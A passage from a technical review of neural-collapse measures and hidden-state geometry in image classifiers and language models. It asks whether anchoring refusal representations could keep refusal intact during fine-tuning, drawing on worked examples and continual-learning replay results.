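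$$V = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2d^2}.$$

With variances of 2 and 2 and means 4 apart, $V = 4/32 = 0.125$. Full collapse makes $V$ zero.

*Safety Anchor* reports average squared distances from the anchor of 2.5 for harmful prompts and 6.8 for harmless ones, which allow a rough estimate of $V$ for refusal. If the two classes have the same variance, $V$ is about 0.58 when the anchor sits exactly at the harmful mean. It is about 0.29 when the anchor is as far from that mean as a typical harmful prompt, in a direction perpendicular to the line between the two class means. Both values are far above 0, the value at complete collapse.

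Papyan and colleagues use a ratio of covariance matrices that covers all the classes at once. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the average covariance of the states around their own class means, and $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class means around their centre. The trace ratio is

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right).$$

The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ only in directions where the class means differ. The ratio therefore excludes spread in every other direction, whereas $V$ weights spread equally in all directions.

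*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a version of $V$ that also ignores irrelevant spread. It takes the variance of one class along the line between the two class means and divides it by $d^2$. The table compares the three measures for two classes in a plane, again with variances of 2 and means 4 apart.

| Direction of the spread | $V$ | Trace ratio | Directional version |
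|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in both directions | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| All along the line between the means | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| All at right angles to that line | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |

If the boundary between the classes is perpendicular to the line between their means, the spread in the last row can't move any state across it. For a readout constraint, the relevant direction is $w_r - w_c$, the difference between the readout rows for refusal and compliance. The variance of the margin measures spread in that direction, but a list of the lowest margins is better because a few prompts close to the boundary may barely change an average.

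Galanti and colleagues also prove an upper bound on classification error in terms of $V$. Suppose a classifier estimates each of two class means from $n$ examples and assigns each new input to the class with the nearer mean. Its expected error is at most $16V(1 + 1/n)$. This bound is useless once $V$ reaches $1/16$, because it then exceeds 1. If the states of each class spread equally in all $p$ dimensions, the bound improves to $16V(1/p + 1/n)$. With $V = 0.3$, $p = 4{,}096$ and $n = 100$, that is about 5%. High-dimensional classes can be easy to tell apart even when $V$ is far from zero, but this guarantee depends on an even spread that the hidden states of real models may not have.

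Small samples also distort $V$. The average of $n$ states lies at a squared distance of about $s/n$ from the true class mean, so two sample means differ even when the classes are identical. The measured $V$ is then about $(n-1)/2$ instead of infinity. With 25 prompts per class, a value near 12 is therefore no evidence of a difference between the classes.

### Comparing the readout with the class means

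Papyan and colleagues measure how well the readout lines up with the class means by scaling the readout and the matrix of centred means to length 1 and taking the squared distance between them. This equals $2 - 2c$, where $c$ is the cosine between the two matrices when each is written as one long vector, so a squared distance of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine of 0.9. Wu and Papyan instead compute a separate cosine for each token, which shows whether alignment varies between classes.

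A behaviour class has no readout row of its own, so a natural substitute is the cosine between $w_r - w_c$ and the vector from the mean of the harmless prompts to the mean of the harmful ones. If the means are 4 apart, moving from one to the other changes the distance to the boundary by 4 when the cosine is 1, but by only 0.4 when it is 0.1. With a cosine that low, the classes could be well separated in a way that barely affects the choice between refusal and compliance.

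The last standard measure, agreement with the nearest-mean rule, is the share of held-out inputs for which the class with the highest logit also has the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues calculated the share of test images on which the two rules disagreed, using means from the training images. Wu and Papyan calculated agreement on validation text and point out that it differs from accuracy, because the two rules can agree on the wrong class. For refusal, a developer can check whether prompts nearer the harmful mean are also the ones where the refusal token has a higher logit than the compliant token.

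### How each measure bears on a constraint

The trace ratio and $V$ are relevant to the premise that the class stays together during fine-tuning, but they measure only how spread out the class is before fine-tuning starts. Alignment measures how much of the distance between the classes contributes to the margin. Agreement tests whether features near the refusal mean also yield a refusal token, as the argument for a representative anchor assumes.

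None of these measures shows whether other prompts will move with the anchor, because that depends on the tangent kernel, which can differ between two networks with identical states.

Measurements repeated after fine-tuning should include distances from the anchor's old state, because if a whole class moves towards compliance together, its variance doesn't change.

### Misleading scores

If $K$ unit vectors sum to zero, their average pairwise cosine is $-1/(K-1)$. Subtracting the mean from any set of vectors makes them sum to zero. So if the centred class means have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is $-1/(K-1)$, whatever the model has learned.

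If four class means lie on a line, two at $+1$ and two at $-1$, the two classes at each point are impossible to tell apart. Of the six pairs, two have cosine 1 and four have cosine $-1$, so the average is $-1/3$, the same as for four perfectly symmetric classes. The two cases differ in the standard deviation of the cosines, which is 0.94 here and zero in the symmetric case.

Abrahao made this mistake in an earlier version of the work. Ten groups of tokens had an average cosine of about $-0.10$, close to the ideal $-0.111$, and Abrahao took this as a sign of collapse. Random groupings of the same tokens did as well or better. Papyan and colleagues avoided this problem by also reporting the standard deviation of the cosines and the average gap between each cosine and $-1/(C-1)$.

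With only two classes, such as refusal and compliance, the symmetry test is uninformative because two class means always have equal lengths and point in opposite directions when measured from their midpoint.

Wu and Papyan divide $V$ by a further $d^2$ to give more weight to pairs of tokens that are hard to tell apart. Unlike $V$, the result depends on scale. In the example with $V = 0.125$, doubling every state leaves $V$ the same but divides the modified measure by four, from 0.0078 to 0.0020.

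Abrahao had used the same modified measure in the earlier version, where it appeared to improve 145-fold from the smallest to the largest model in Pythia, a family of language models built for comparing sizes. Abrahao attributes a factor of 64 to the growth in state dimension from 512 to 4,096. With the ordinary $V$, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. A control that grouped tokens by part of speech had seemed to confirm the improvement, but it used the same flawed measure. The models that Wu and Papyan compared ranged in width from 64 to 1,024, so comparisons between them also need the ordinary $V$.

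**Clusters found by an algorithm.** The k-means algorithm divides points into groups to minimise the spread within each group, so it finds fairly tight groups in almost any cloud of points. Abrahao used it to group token classes, then compared the normalised variance of these groups with that of shuffled groups. On the large text sample, shuffling raised the normalised variance by a factor of 703 to 865, which looks like overwhelming evidence of learned structure.

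Abrahao then repeated the procedure on random points drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the real data. These points contain no linguistic structure, but shuffling still raised their normalised variance by a factor of 458 to 769. Across both text samples, the real effect was only 1.1 to 1.75 times the random one. This strict test may understate what the model learned, because real clusters help shape the covariance used to generate the random points. The excess over this matched random baseline is still much better evidence than the raw ratio.

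Shuffling the labels of behaviour classes tests whether two sets of prompts differ at all, but they may differ in length, topic or format as well as in harmfulness. A better null shuffles labels only among prompts that match in length, topic and format. Abrahao did something similar when testing whether groups of common tokens lie closer to the centre of all the states. The average correlation was $-0.61$, but shuffling tokens among others of similar frequency still gave $-0.44$, so token frequency accounted for most of the effect.

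Abrahao also built a detector for unfamiliar text from distances to group centres. It scored 0.91 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. But only about 500 common tokens had a precomputed distance, and all the others received a default value. On the common tokens alone, the score fell to between 0.36 and 0.45, so the detector was in effect counting uncommon tokens. Dropping prompts or giving them default values could likewise produce a result on its own, so the effect of that step is worth checking.

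### From training data to unseen data

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran distinguish collapse on training data from two kinds of collapse on test data. In training collapse, the features of all training inputs in a class approach a single point as training continues. In weak test collapse, the features of each new input approach one of the class points, possibly the wrong one, while in strong test collapse they approach the point for the input's own class.

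Their definitions require this for a training set of any size. Strong collapse is then practically impossible, because even a network trained on ten examples would have to classify new inputs as accurately as the best possible classifier. Weak collapse is possible in principle, but the network would have to map a continuous range of new images to a few points.

Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets for 80,000 steps each, until the training loss was close to zero. They measured clustering by dividing the average squared distance of features from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from their centre. This ratio stayed well above zero on test images in every setting. It was much lower on training images, though not always near zero. On the hardest datasets, features can fail to collapse even in training. *Reducing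 Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the corresponding ratio in the original collapse experiments was about $10^{-4}$ for handwritten digits but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet photographs.

In another experiment, Hui and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more images, the spread on test data fell while the spread on training data rose, so ranking these networks by training spread would put them in the wrong order for unseen inputs. Part of this pattern arises because training stopped after a finite time. With unlimited training, they expect the training spread to reach zero for every dataset size, while the test spread would still depend on the amount of data.

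Galanti and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. They prove that, with high probability,

$$V_{\text{unseen}} \le (V_{\text{train}} + B)(1 + A)^2,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are sampling errors that typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ training examples per class. These errors can matter more than the training score. If $V_{\text{train}} = 0.01$, $A = 0.2$ and $B = 0.05$, the bound is 0.086, and perfect collapse in training would lower it only to 0.072.

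They also trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes from four image datasets. During training, $V$ fell on both the training images and new images of the same classes. Networks trained on more classes also had lower $V$ on entirely new classes, though it remained fairly large for three of the four datasets.

These findings are compatible because the two groups set different standards. Hui and colleagues find that, with a fixed amount of data, the spread on new inputs doesn't go to zero. Galanti and colleagues find that this spread does fall, and that more data brings it closer to the training value. A readout constraint doesn't need zero spread, so the negative result doesn't rule it out, but a score from training prompts can't establish that it will work.

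Later theory supports this reading. Sakamoto and Sato, in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025), prove that the gap between training and population variance within a class is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples in the class. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that one training procedure gives both near-collapse and a test error that shrinks with more data, provided a linear rule can separate the classes with a margin. Without such an assumption, collapse in training is weak evidence of test accuracy. Kothapalli's review, *Neural Collapse* (2022), describes experiments where networks trained with different optimisers all collapsed on the training images but differed in test performance.

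The guarantees for new inputs of the same class assume that those inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. A harmful request in an unfamiliar language or disguised as fiction may fall outside that distribution, so evaluators should include such prompts in a held-out set and report the spread of their features separately.

Collapse can also make later learning harder. Hui and colleagues trained networks to separate CIFAR-10 animals from objects, then fine-tuned them to recognise the individual classes. Networks that started from more collapsed checkpoints ended up less accurate. If all the animals occupy one point, the final state no longer distinguishes a cat from a horse, and fine-tuning has to restore that distinction. A developer who deliberately tightens a class to make anchoring easier may therefore leave the model less able to learn new distinctions within that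 class.

### Minority collapse

Unequal class sizes can cause a failure that within-class spread does not detect. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied a simplified network whose features are free vectors of limited average size. They gave each common class $R$ times as many examples as each rare class. As $R$ grows, the readout rows for the rare classes move closer together, an effect they call minority collapse. In their calculations the rows become identical at a finite value of $R$, and their theorem proves that the differences vanish as $R$ goes to infinity.

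When two readout rows are identical, the margin between their classes is zero for every hidden state. Within-class spread can still look perfect, because in the same model the features of each class gather at their mean under mild conditions. An average over all pairs of classes can also hide the problem. With seven common and three rare classes, for example, only 3 of the 45 pairs consist of two rare classes. The cosines between the readout rows of rare classes are therefore worth checking separately.

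Fang, He and colleagues found the same pattern in real image classifiers. With seven common classes, a ResNet18's rows for the rare classes merged at $R = 5{,}000$ on CIFAR-10 and at $R = 3{,}000$ on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the rows merge at a lower ratio.

The damage extended to test images. In one FashionMNIST experiment, each rare class had six training images, and networks did worse on the rare classes when each common class had 6,000 images than when it also had six. In the unbalanced setting, a VGG11 network with five common and five rare classes got 20% of the rare test images right. Repeating the rare images during training raised this to 57%, but repeating them 1,000 times, enough to balance the classes fully, never gave the best test accuracy. Repetition helped a ResNet18 with seven common classes much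 less, raising its accuracy on the rare classes from 5.5% to 8.1%.

A frozen readout prevents this failure during fine-tuning because its rows can't move. If the readout is trainable, mixing a small replay buffer of refusals with many ordinary examples creates the same kind of imbalance.

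## Reading the measurements in language models

Papyan and colleagues trained image classifiers past zero error and found that the states of each class drew together until they had almost no spread. But in the language models measured so far, states that precede the same token stay widely scattered. A developer who finds this scatter needs to know whether more training would remove it or whether the model is using it, because the answer affects what an anchor can represent.

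### What the broken conditions do to the geometry

Next-token training breaks all four of the usual conditions for collapse. With more tokens than dimensions, the class means can't form the symmetric arrangement, so some must lean towards one another. For $C$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $C > d$, the average squared cosine over pairs is at least

$$\frac{C-d}{d(C-1)}.$$

The TinyStories dataset uses 29,233 different tokens. In a model with 1,024 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between class means is therefore at least 0.03, about 900 times its value in the symmetric arrangement. At best, a model can spread the means evenly over a sphere, an arrangement called hyperspherical uniformity.

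Unequal token frequencies distort the arrangement further. In TinyStories, a token appears about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000, so common tokens influence the loss far more than rare ones.

Ambiguous contexts and short training together prevent collapse in language models. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that long contexts almost never occur twice, so each nearly always appears in the data with just one next token. A large enough model could memorise them all and collapse. But with only a few passes over the data, a language model learns to treat similar contexts alike, which often continue differently. The model then has to divide its probability among several tokens, and it can't do that if every state sits at the mean of a single token class.

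### Small models trained on children's stories

Wu and Papyan were the first to systematically study collapse in next-token prediction. They trained 230 models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, varying the width, depth, number of passes over the data and weight decay. To separate the effect of collapse from that of size, they also trained 21 copies of a two-layer model of width 768, changing only the order of the training data.

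The table shows how each property changed with larger models and longer training, and how closely it tracked validation loss (the prediction error on held-out stories) among the 21 copies. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in loss that a property accounts for, and $p$ is the probability that a link at least that strong would arise by chance.

| Property | Trend with scale | $R^2$ at fixed size | $p$ |
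|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class spread | Fell | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths of class means | Improved | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles between class means | Mixed | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Even spread over a sphere | Improved | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Average alignment of readout rows with class means | Hardly changed | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Consistency of that alignment across tokens | Improved | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Agreement with the nearest-mean rule | Rose | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

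The fall in within-class spread may not indicate progress towards collapse, because it was measured with the scale-dependent version of $V$. Wu and Papyan found that class means lie farther from their centre in wider and longer-trained models, which would lower this version of $V$ even if the relative spread stayed the same.

The mixed result for angles is also hard to interpret. The average cosine fell to a plateau of about 0.001, while its coefficient of variation rose. That coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it can rise simply because the mean shrinks.

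On average, the readout rows were no better aligned with the class means in larger models, so these models did not turn a greater share of the distance between classes into margin. Within the fixed-size group, however, average alignment correlated with loss.

With seven tests, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require $p$ below about 0.007. Even spread over the sphere, average alignment and nearest-mean agreement meet this threshold, but within-class spread, the property that the anchoring conjecture starts from, does not. The 21 copies were trained for only one pass over the data, so the link could be stronger or weaker in models trained for longer.

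### Where the variance lies in larger models

Abrahao measured 14 pretrained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Instead of giving one score, Abrahao split the total variance of the hidden states into three parts:

1. **Within token:** the spread of contexts around the mean of the token that follows them.
2. **Token identity:** the spread of token means around the mean of their category. The main analysis used ten categories, which the k-means algorithm formed from tokens with similar means.
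3. **Between categories:** the spread of category means around the overall mean.

The three variances always add up to the total variance. Suppose states have one coordinate, and two equally common categories have means of 3 and −3. Each category contains two equally common tokens, whose means lie 2 above and 2 below the category mean. Each token's states lie 9 above or below the token's own mean, depending on the context. The variance is then $9^2 = 81$ across contexts for the same token, $2^2 = 4$ between tokens in the same category, and $3^2 = 9$ between categories. These are 86%, 4% and 10% of the total of 94.

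Real models look much like this. The table gives the shares for five of the 14 models, along with the average normalised variance $V$ between pairs of categories.

| Model | Within token | Token identity | Between categories | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 4.6 |
| Pythia-1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 9.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% | 5.1 |
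| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% | 2.6 |

In 13 models, the within-token share was between 79% and 91% and the between-category share between 4% and 12%. The exception was GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost on a single line. Abrahao treats it as a degenerate case.

The shares showed no consistent trend with model size. The between-category share tended to be lower in larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models but higher in larger GPT-2 models. It changed little when Abrahao extended the analysis from about 500 tokens to more than 24,000, or switched from Wikipedia text to a sample of the Pile, a collection of web text, books and code. Each token counts in proportion to its frequency, so the figures mainly describe common tokens.

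### Why some spread has to remain

Suppose a model must predict which of two tokens, A or B, comes next. A has probability 0.9 in half of all contexts and 0.1 in the other half. If every context had the same final hidden state, the model would have to give A the same probability everywhere. The best choice would be 0.5, for an average loss of 1 bit per prediction. Knowing which half a context belongs to reduces the loss to 0.47 bits, so sharing one state adds 0.53 bits.

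To match both probabilities, the model's log-odds must be $\ln 9 = 2.20$ in the first half and −2.20 in the second, a difference of 4.39. The log-odds of A over B are $(w_A - w_B)\cdot h$, so the two groups of states must be at least $4.39/\|w_A - w_B\|$ apart. If $\|w_A - w_B\| = 1.41$, as in the earlier example of refusal and compliance, the minimum distance is 3.1.

The separation also appears within each token class. Of the contexts that A follows, 90% come from the first half and 10% from the second, so the class contains two groups of states. Along the direction of $w_A - w_B$, the variance of the log-odds within each class is 1.74 and the class means are 3.52 apart, which gives $V = 0.14$. Even a model that predicted these tokens perfectly would not reach $V = 0$.

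Abrahao proves a general version for a choice between two tokens. Let $\bar q$ be the average probability of A, $I$ the average information (in nats) that the context gives about the choice, and $R$ an upper limit on $\|w_A - w_B\|$. The variance $D$ of the states in which the model makes this choice must satisfy

$$D \ge \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)\,I}{R^2}.$$

The proof has three steps. First, if the context carries information about the choice, the probability of A must vary across contexts. Second, the logistic function, which turns log-odds into probabilities, has a slope of at most 1/4, so the variance of the log-odds must be at least 16 times that of the probability. Third, with fixed readout rows, the log-odds can vary only if the state changes.

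In the example, $I$ is 0.37 nats and the bound is $1.47/R^2$, while the smallest variance that fits both probabilities is $4.83/R^2$. The bound is looser in real models. Across 286 pairs of tokens in four models, Abrahao found that the variance of the log-odds was typically 21 times the minimum.

The bound is a conjecture for categories with more than two tokens. Abrahao expects it to weaken as categories grow, by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 at about 500 tokens, where it would barely constrain the size of the spread.

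Even the proved version rules out less than the title *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* suggests. If the readout rows are longer, states can be closer together and still produce the same log-odds. The bound also doesn't involve the distance between categories, so $V$ could be small if the categories were far enough apart.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) rule out exact collapse more broadly. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, they prove that a transformer with standard random initialisation, trained for any finite number of gradient descent steps, gives different prompts different final hidden states with probability one. They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts in several models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no two the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair at the final layer was 0.62 apart.

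The theorem implies that an anchor's state always differs from those of other prompts, but it sets no minimum distance, so the states can still form very tight clusters. A penalty on the whole state preserves these differences along with whatever produces refusal.

### The rise, fall and partial return of categories

Abrahao found that the leftover spread rose and fell across saved training checkpoints of the Pythia models, whereas it should shrink steadily if it were simply unfinished collapse. The between-category share began at about 3%, rose sharply between steps 32 and 64, and peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps. It then fell to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of the six sizes studied, it rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, as in Pythia-160M, where it went from 6.5% to 11.4%. It rose only slightly in the largest model and continued to decline in Pythia-1B.

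Abrahao then repeated the analysis on OLMo-2-1B, a model from a different family, with four criteria fixed in advance. The between-category share was 20.1% after about 1 billion tokens of training, 8.3% after 21 billion, 12.4% after 1.3 trillion and 10.8% after 4 trillion. The results met three of the criteria. The fourth required $V$ to rise by at least 30% from its early minimum, but $V$ rose by only 21%.

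The categories came from each model's final checkpoint and fit that checkpoint best, which could exaggerate the late recovery. But in OLMo-2, grouping tokens by part of speech, which doesn't depend on the model's states, gave the same pattern, with a peak of 12.8%, a low of 5.0% and a recovery to 8.4%.

Zhao and colleagues got a different result when they trained small transformers on invented languages in which each input has exactly one correct label. In one language, an input such as "dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle", and no two labels count as closer than any other two. Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or shape still had similar states. After as many as 10,000 passes over 800 examples, the larger models' states had moved towards the symmetric arrangement and lost most of that similarity.

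Those models had time to memorise every label, whereas a model trained on ordinary text has to keep using similarities between contexts. This difference probably explains why categories partly returned in Pythia and OLMo-2. Zhao and colleagues also found that shared attributes could remain visible in earlier layers after labels dominated near the readout, which is another reason to measure at the layer that the penalty constrains.

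### Unfinished collapse or stored information

The leftover spread within a class may be noise that a better model would remove. If so, larger models should have tighter classes, a single anchor should represent its class more accurately, and a developer could tighten a class before anchoring it without losing much. Abrahao favours another interpretation, that the spread stores information about the context. In that case, the spread would persist in larger models, and tightening a class would make the model worse at distinguishing the members of that class.

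There was no trend with size, and the within-token share grew while predictions improved. Both results favour the stored-information explanation. Abrahao also found that, with ten categories, about 60% of the prediction loss came from choosing a token within a category, so the model's task depends a good deal on distinctions finer than the category.

The most specific evidence concerns the token-identity part. For each category, Abrahao estimated how much information the context gives about which of its tokens comes next. Categories where the context gives more information had more widely spread token means in all 16 combinations of model and grouping, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.85 for groupings with more than ten categories. The information estimated from one model also predicted the spread in another (median correlation 0.76), so the correlation isn't just a result of both quantities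 describing the same model's logits.

But token identity accounts for only 4–13% of the variance. The much larger within-token part showed no relationship with this information. Abrahao suggests it stores context for the rest of the model's predictions. Some of it may also serve later tokens, because the main measurements come from the second-to-last layer, and the final layer's attention can still use those vectors at other positions.

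In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) removed directions from models' hidden states and tested the models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, the accuracy of OLMo-2-7B fell from 97.0% to 15.5%. When they removed only those ten, it was 96.6%. At least on this test, the model needs many directions in which its states vary relatively little, but it can do without the ten in which they vary most.

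Some of the spread is therefore necessary, but how much is unknown. The spread affects anchoring most along $w_r - w_c$, and the information that distinguishes a question about explosives from one about forged money may lie mostly in other directions. That information could still make the two prompts respond differently to fine-tuning.

### From token classes to behaviour classes

A behaviour class can be narrow even when the token class containing it is wide. Suppose half the contexts before "I" are harmful requests whose states average 5 on some coordinate, and half are harmless requests whose states average −5. If each group has a variance of 1, the token class has a variance of 26. An anchor near 5 could still represent the refusals well.

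Conversely, if half of all refusals begin with "I" and half with "Sorry", each token class could be tight while the refusals as a whole form two distant clusters. An anchor from one cluster would provide little information about the other.

The measurements also sample different states. A token class includes states preceded by many different words, and taking states only at the end of a fixed chat template removes much of that variation. The rough estimate of $V$ for refusal from *Safety Anchor* was between 0.29 and 0.58, compared with 2.6 to 9.9 for Abrahao's categories. The models, layers and texts differ, so these ranges don't establish that refusal states cluster more tightly, but they show why token-class figures can't replace a direct measurement on prompts.

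The information bound hardly restricts a refusal class either. Suppose a chat model gives its refusal token a probability of 0.99 on half of all harmful prompts and 0.95 on the rest. A shared state that gives the token a probability of 0.97 would lose only 0.01 bits per prompt, compared with 0.53 bits in the example with tokens A and B. If the first-token probabilities were exactly the same for every harmful prompt, the bound would be zero, and next-token prediction would allow the class to collapse without forcing it to.

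Earlier theory described by Zhao and colleagues supports the idea that stock openings draw refused prompts together. In this theory, contexts with overlapping sets of next tokens develop similar states. For example, "San Francisco is famous for its" can precede "skyscrapers", "beaches" or "restaurants", so its state would end up near those of other contexts with the same continuations.

Coarse classes can collapse in a transformer when it is trained directly on their labels. Súkeník and colleagues trained transformers to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with 5,000 passes over the data, and found that the measures of collapse improved as they added layers, up to 34 blocks. They do not expect collapse in language pretraining, where one context can have many continuations, but they list detecting harmful content among the tasks that meet their condition of one label per input.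 Refusal training lies between pretraining and classification because it teaches the model to give many prompts a similar response, but also trains every later token of that response and usually mixes in other tasks.

Studies of social bias show that training for one behaviour can change the geometry of a small part of the vocabulary. In *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured collapse on 425 gender-related words in BERT, a model that predicts missing words, and in three versions of it that other researchers had trained to reduce gender bias.

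The alignment between readout rows and class means became more consistent from word to word in all three versions, and no other property improved in all three. The standard deviation of the cosines fell from 0.096 to 0.070 in one version, from 0.063 to 0.056 in another and from 0.062 to 0.056 in the third. Within-class spread, $V$, fell from 0.97 to 0.79 in the first version but rose in the other two, from 2.43 to 3.01 and from 2.36 to 2.51.

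Across the whole vocabulary, most differences between BERT and the debiased versions were smaller, and in one version the alignment became less consistent. A developer who averaged over every token could therefore miss a change that mattered for the target behaviour. For the same reason, refusal needs its own measurements on the relevant prompts. The BERT results also show that a model can change its behaviour as intended without its classes becoming tighter.

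### How post-training changes the variety of features

Abrahao studied models before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and so did Wu and Papyan. Developers who want to preserve refusal start from a model that has already been post-trained, which may have changed its geometry.

Most studies of this stage measure the variety of hidden states across many inputs instead of the spread within a class. A common measure is effective rank. If $p_i$ is the share of variance along the $i$th principal direction, the effective rank is

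$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Ten directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 10. Two directions with shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4.

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through the post-training of Tülu 3.1, an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B. It rose during supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and rose further during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It then fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

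Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, report the opposite for supervised fine-tuning. They trained a model on general instructions, then maths, then code, then refusals. Effective rank divided by the number of dimensions fell at every stage, from 0.74 at the start to 0.58 after refusal training.

The two groups used different models and different training data. Li and colleagues took only the last token of each text, while Liu and colleagues sampled tokens throughout prompts and responses, where repeated refusal phrases could reduce the variety. The falling figures come from one sequence of stages in one model family, so they are weak evidence for a general rule. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) finds that the direction of change during alignment training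 depends strongly on the starting model, which is another reason the results may disagree.

Even a reliable fall in effective rank wouldn't show that refusal had become a tight class, because two compact, well-separated clusters and one long, continuous cloud can both have an effective rank near 1. An anchor could represent a whole cluster in the first case, but in the second the anchor's class might extend to the boundary with compliance.

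*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that one model kept only 36% of its original variety of answers to GSM8K maths problems after supervised fine-tuning. Less varied answers do not necessarily mean that the hidden states have moved closer together. A model can give the same stock refusal to a thousand prompts while the prompts' hidden states remain far apart, provided that they all lie on the same side of the decision boundary.

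The kind of training seems to affect how far existing structure moves. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares features before and after training and finds that supervised fine-tuning adds many new ones and suppresses others, while reinforcement learning mostly preserves the original set. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) likewise finds that supervised fine-tuning moves structures linked to behaviour farther from the base model than reinforcement learning does, and suggests that DPO may preserve more of them. The fine-tuning that weakens refusal, whether harmful or benign, is usually supervised, so earlier measurements may quickly go out of date in the cases where a readout constraint is needed most.

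Based on the rise in effective rank during supervised fine-tuning, Li and colleagues suggest that the tangent kernel is nearly diagonal, meaning that each training example mainly changes the model's response to itself. Such a kernel would be bad for anchoring, but they did not measure it directly. Lu, Xu and colleagues did estimate the kernel for refusal training and found substantial overlap between different prompts, so the kernel may depend on which prompts and training data a developer uses.

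## Checking the prediction on image classifiers

Direct tests of anchoring in language models are scarce, but researchers have run a similar experiment on image classifiers many times. In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks, and researchers then measure how well it still performs the early ones. A common remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes a few stored examples of each old task into later training. The stored examples resemble anchors, and the other old examples resemble the harmful prompts outside the anchor set. But replay trains the network to label each stored example correctly, whereas a readout constraint holds each anchor's features in place.

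### Deep and shallow forgetting

*Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) measures forgetting in two ways. Shallow forgetting is the drop in the network's accuracy on an old task. Deep forgetting is the drop in the accuracy of a linear probe, a new linear classifier fitted to the network's frozen features with the full labelled data. If the probe still works when the network's answers are wrong, the features still separate the classes and the head is mapping them to the wrong labels.

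They divided each dataset into ten tasks and trained until the error on each task stopped improving, with three random seeds per setting.

| Images | Network | Starting weights | Passes over the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | ResNet18 | Random | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | Pretrained on ImageNet | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | ResNet18 | Random | 200 |
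| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | ResNet50 | Pretrained on ImageNet | 80 |

The replay buffer held from 0% to 100% of the old data, including sizes such as 1%, 5% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, 1% is five images per class. Every batch contained equal amounts of data from all the tasks so far, so by the tenth task nine-tenths of each batch was replayed data. This balance prevents minority collapse, where the readout rows of rare classes merge.

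The experiments covered three setups. In class-incremental learning, each task adds new classes and a single head chooses among all of them. In domain-incremental learning, each task brings new images for the same labels. In task-incremental learning, each task has its own head, and the tester specifies which head to use. Fine-tuning a language model is most like the domain-incremental case, since the text changes but the vocabulary doesn't.

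Small replay buffers removed most of the deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting shrank much more slowly, and the gap between the two closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data, though it was smaller with separate heads. Pretrained networks had almost no deep forgetting even with very little replay, which is encouraging for language models, since they are pretrained too. Less encouragingly, domain-incremental learning caused about as much deep forgetting as class-incremental learning.

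Lanzillotta and colleagues also tried a version with fewer feature dimensions than classes, as in a language model. They split CIFAR-100 into four tasks, reduced the features of a ResNet18 to 10 dimensions and replayed 5% of the old data. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |
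| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |

Deep forgetting was still smaller than shallow forgetting, but the features also became considerably less separable. In the domain-incremental case, deep forgetting was three-quarters as large as shallow forgetting, so refitting the head would have recovered only about a quarter of the loss. The claim that small buffers preserve separability therefore depends on the feature space having enough room.

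### Why the head misreads features that are still separable

The explanation in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* has four steps:

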